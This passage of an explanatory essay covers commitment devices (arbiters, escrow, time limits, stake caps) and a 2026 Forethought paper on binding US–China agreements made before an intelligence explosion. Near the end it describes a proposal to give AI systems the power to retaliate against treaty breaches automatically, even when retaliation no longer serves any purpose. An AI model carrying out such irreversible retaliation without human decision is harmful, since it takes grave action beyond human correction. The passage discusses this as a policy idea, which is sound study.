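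As with the promise itself, more specific wording leaves less room for this. "Unless a mechanic reports that he damaged my car" is much harder to stretch, although it won't cover a driver who drained the fuel tank. The earlier self has to choose between a narrow clause that misses some good reasons for release and a broad one that its later self can abuse.

An exception can be worded more broadly if a third party decides when it applies. Suppose the hitchhiker has good grounds for release on 2% of rides, and an arbiter always recognizes them but also wrongly grants 5% of groundless requests. If asking is free, the hitchhiker will ask every time, and its reliability is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. If asking costs $60, a groundless request loses money on average, because it saves only 0.05 × $1,000 = $50. The hitchhiker then asks only when it has good grounds, so its reliability rises to 0.98.

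The arbiter may have interests of its own. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites Akbarpour and Li's work on auctioneers who can exploit what they know, which makes many standard auction designs unworkable unless the auctioneer is also bound. An arbiter who takes a share of the money the hitchhiker saves would likewise grant too many releases.

The earlier self can also ensure that its later self wouldn't profit from being released. Suppose the hitchhiker has put $1,000 in escrow, and the money goes to charity instead of the driver if the hitchhiker proves that the driver cheated. The later self loses the $1,000 either way, so it has no financial reason to invent a grievance. But this works only for exceptions that concern the other party's conduct. If the hitchhiker needs the $1,000 for an emergency, sending it to charity doesn't help.

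### Agreements made before the outcome is known

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, applies these questions to agreements about what happens after an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly speed up further progress. Forethought points out that some deals are possible only while neither side knows how things will turn out, just as a homeowner can only insure a house against lightning before it strikes. This is a reason not to wait until humanity knows more before making any lasting agreements, as many people think it should.

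In the main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of getting far enough ahead to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that each side cares equally about every doubling of its resources. The gamble is then only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, because going from 1 to 100 and going from 100 to 10,000 are both hundredfold increases. An agreement to split the resources equally would give each side 5,000.

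The deal becomes harder to make as the two sides learn who is likely to win. Forethought calculates that both prefer an even split only while each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Here, even information that takes no effort to get can do harm, although neither side is predicting the other, because what each side learns changes which terms it will accept.

The parties may commit before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

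One safeguard is to agree for a limited time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one side has become stronger by the time of the review, it can demand better terms, and the other side loses much of the insurance it wanted. Since both can foresee this, they may race for the stronger position as the date approaches, and the original deal may collapse early.

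Another safeguard is a cap on how much anyone can stake, such as 10% of their future resources. For someone who values every doubling of their resources equally, losing 99% of them is about 44 times as bad as losing 10%. A cap can therefore reduce L much more than it reduces B, so the parties can accept a higher chance of error.

The parties could also agree to cancel the deal if some future AI model concludes that it was badly conceived. Forethought distinguishes two complaints that a party might bring to such a model. A party that loses a fair bet will regret it, but that is no reason to cancel, since every insurance contract leaves one side worse off in hindsight. A party that reasoned badly from what it could have known at the time has a better case. An open-minded updateless agent applies a similar standard to itself, setting aside how things turned out and asking whether the commitment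 was sensible at the start. Here, however, the judge need not be the party that wants to cancel.

The parties have to negotiate who the judge will be, and the loser will have a reason to present bad luck as bad reasoning. Enforcement raises a similar problem. Forethought suggests that each country could give the power to retaliate against a breach to AI systems that would act even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. Such a system would need a way to stand down after a false alarm, but a country that had broken the agreement would also claim that the alarm was false.
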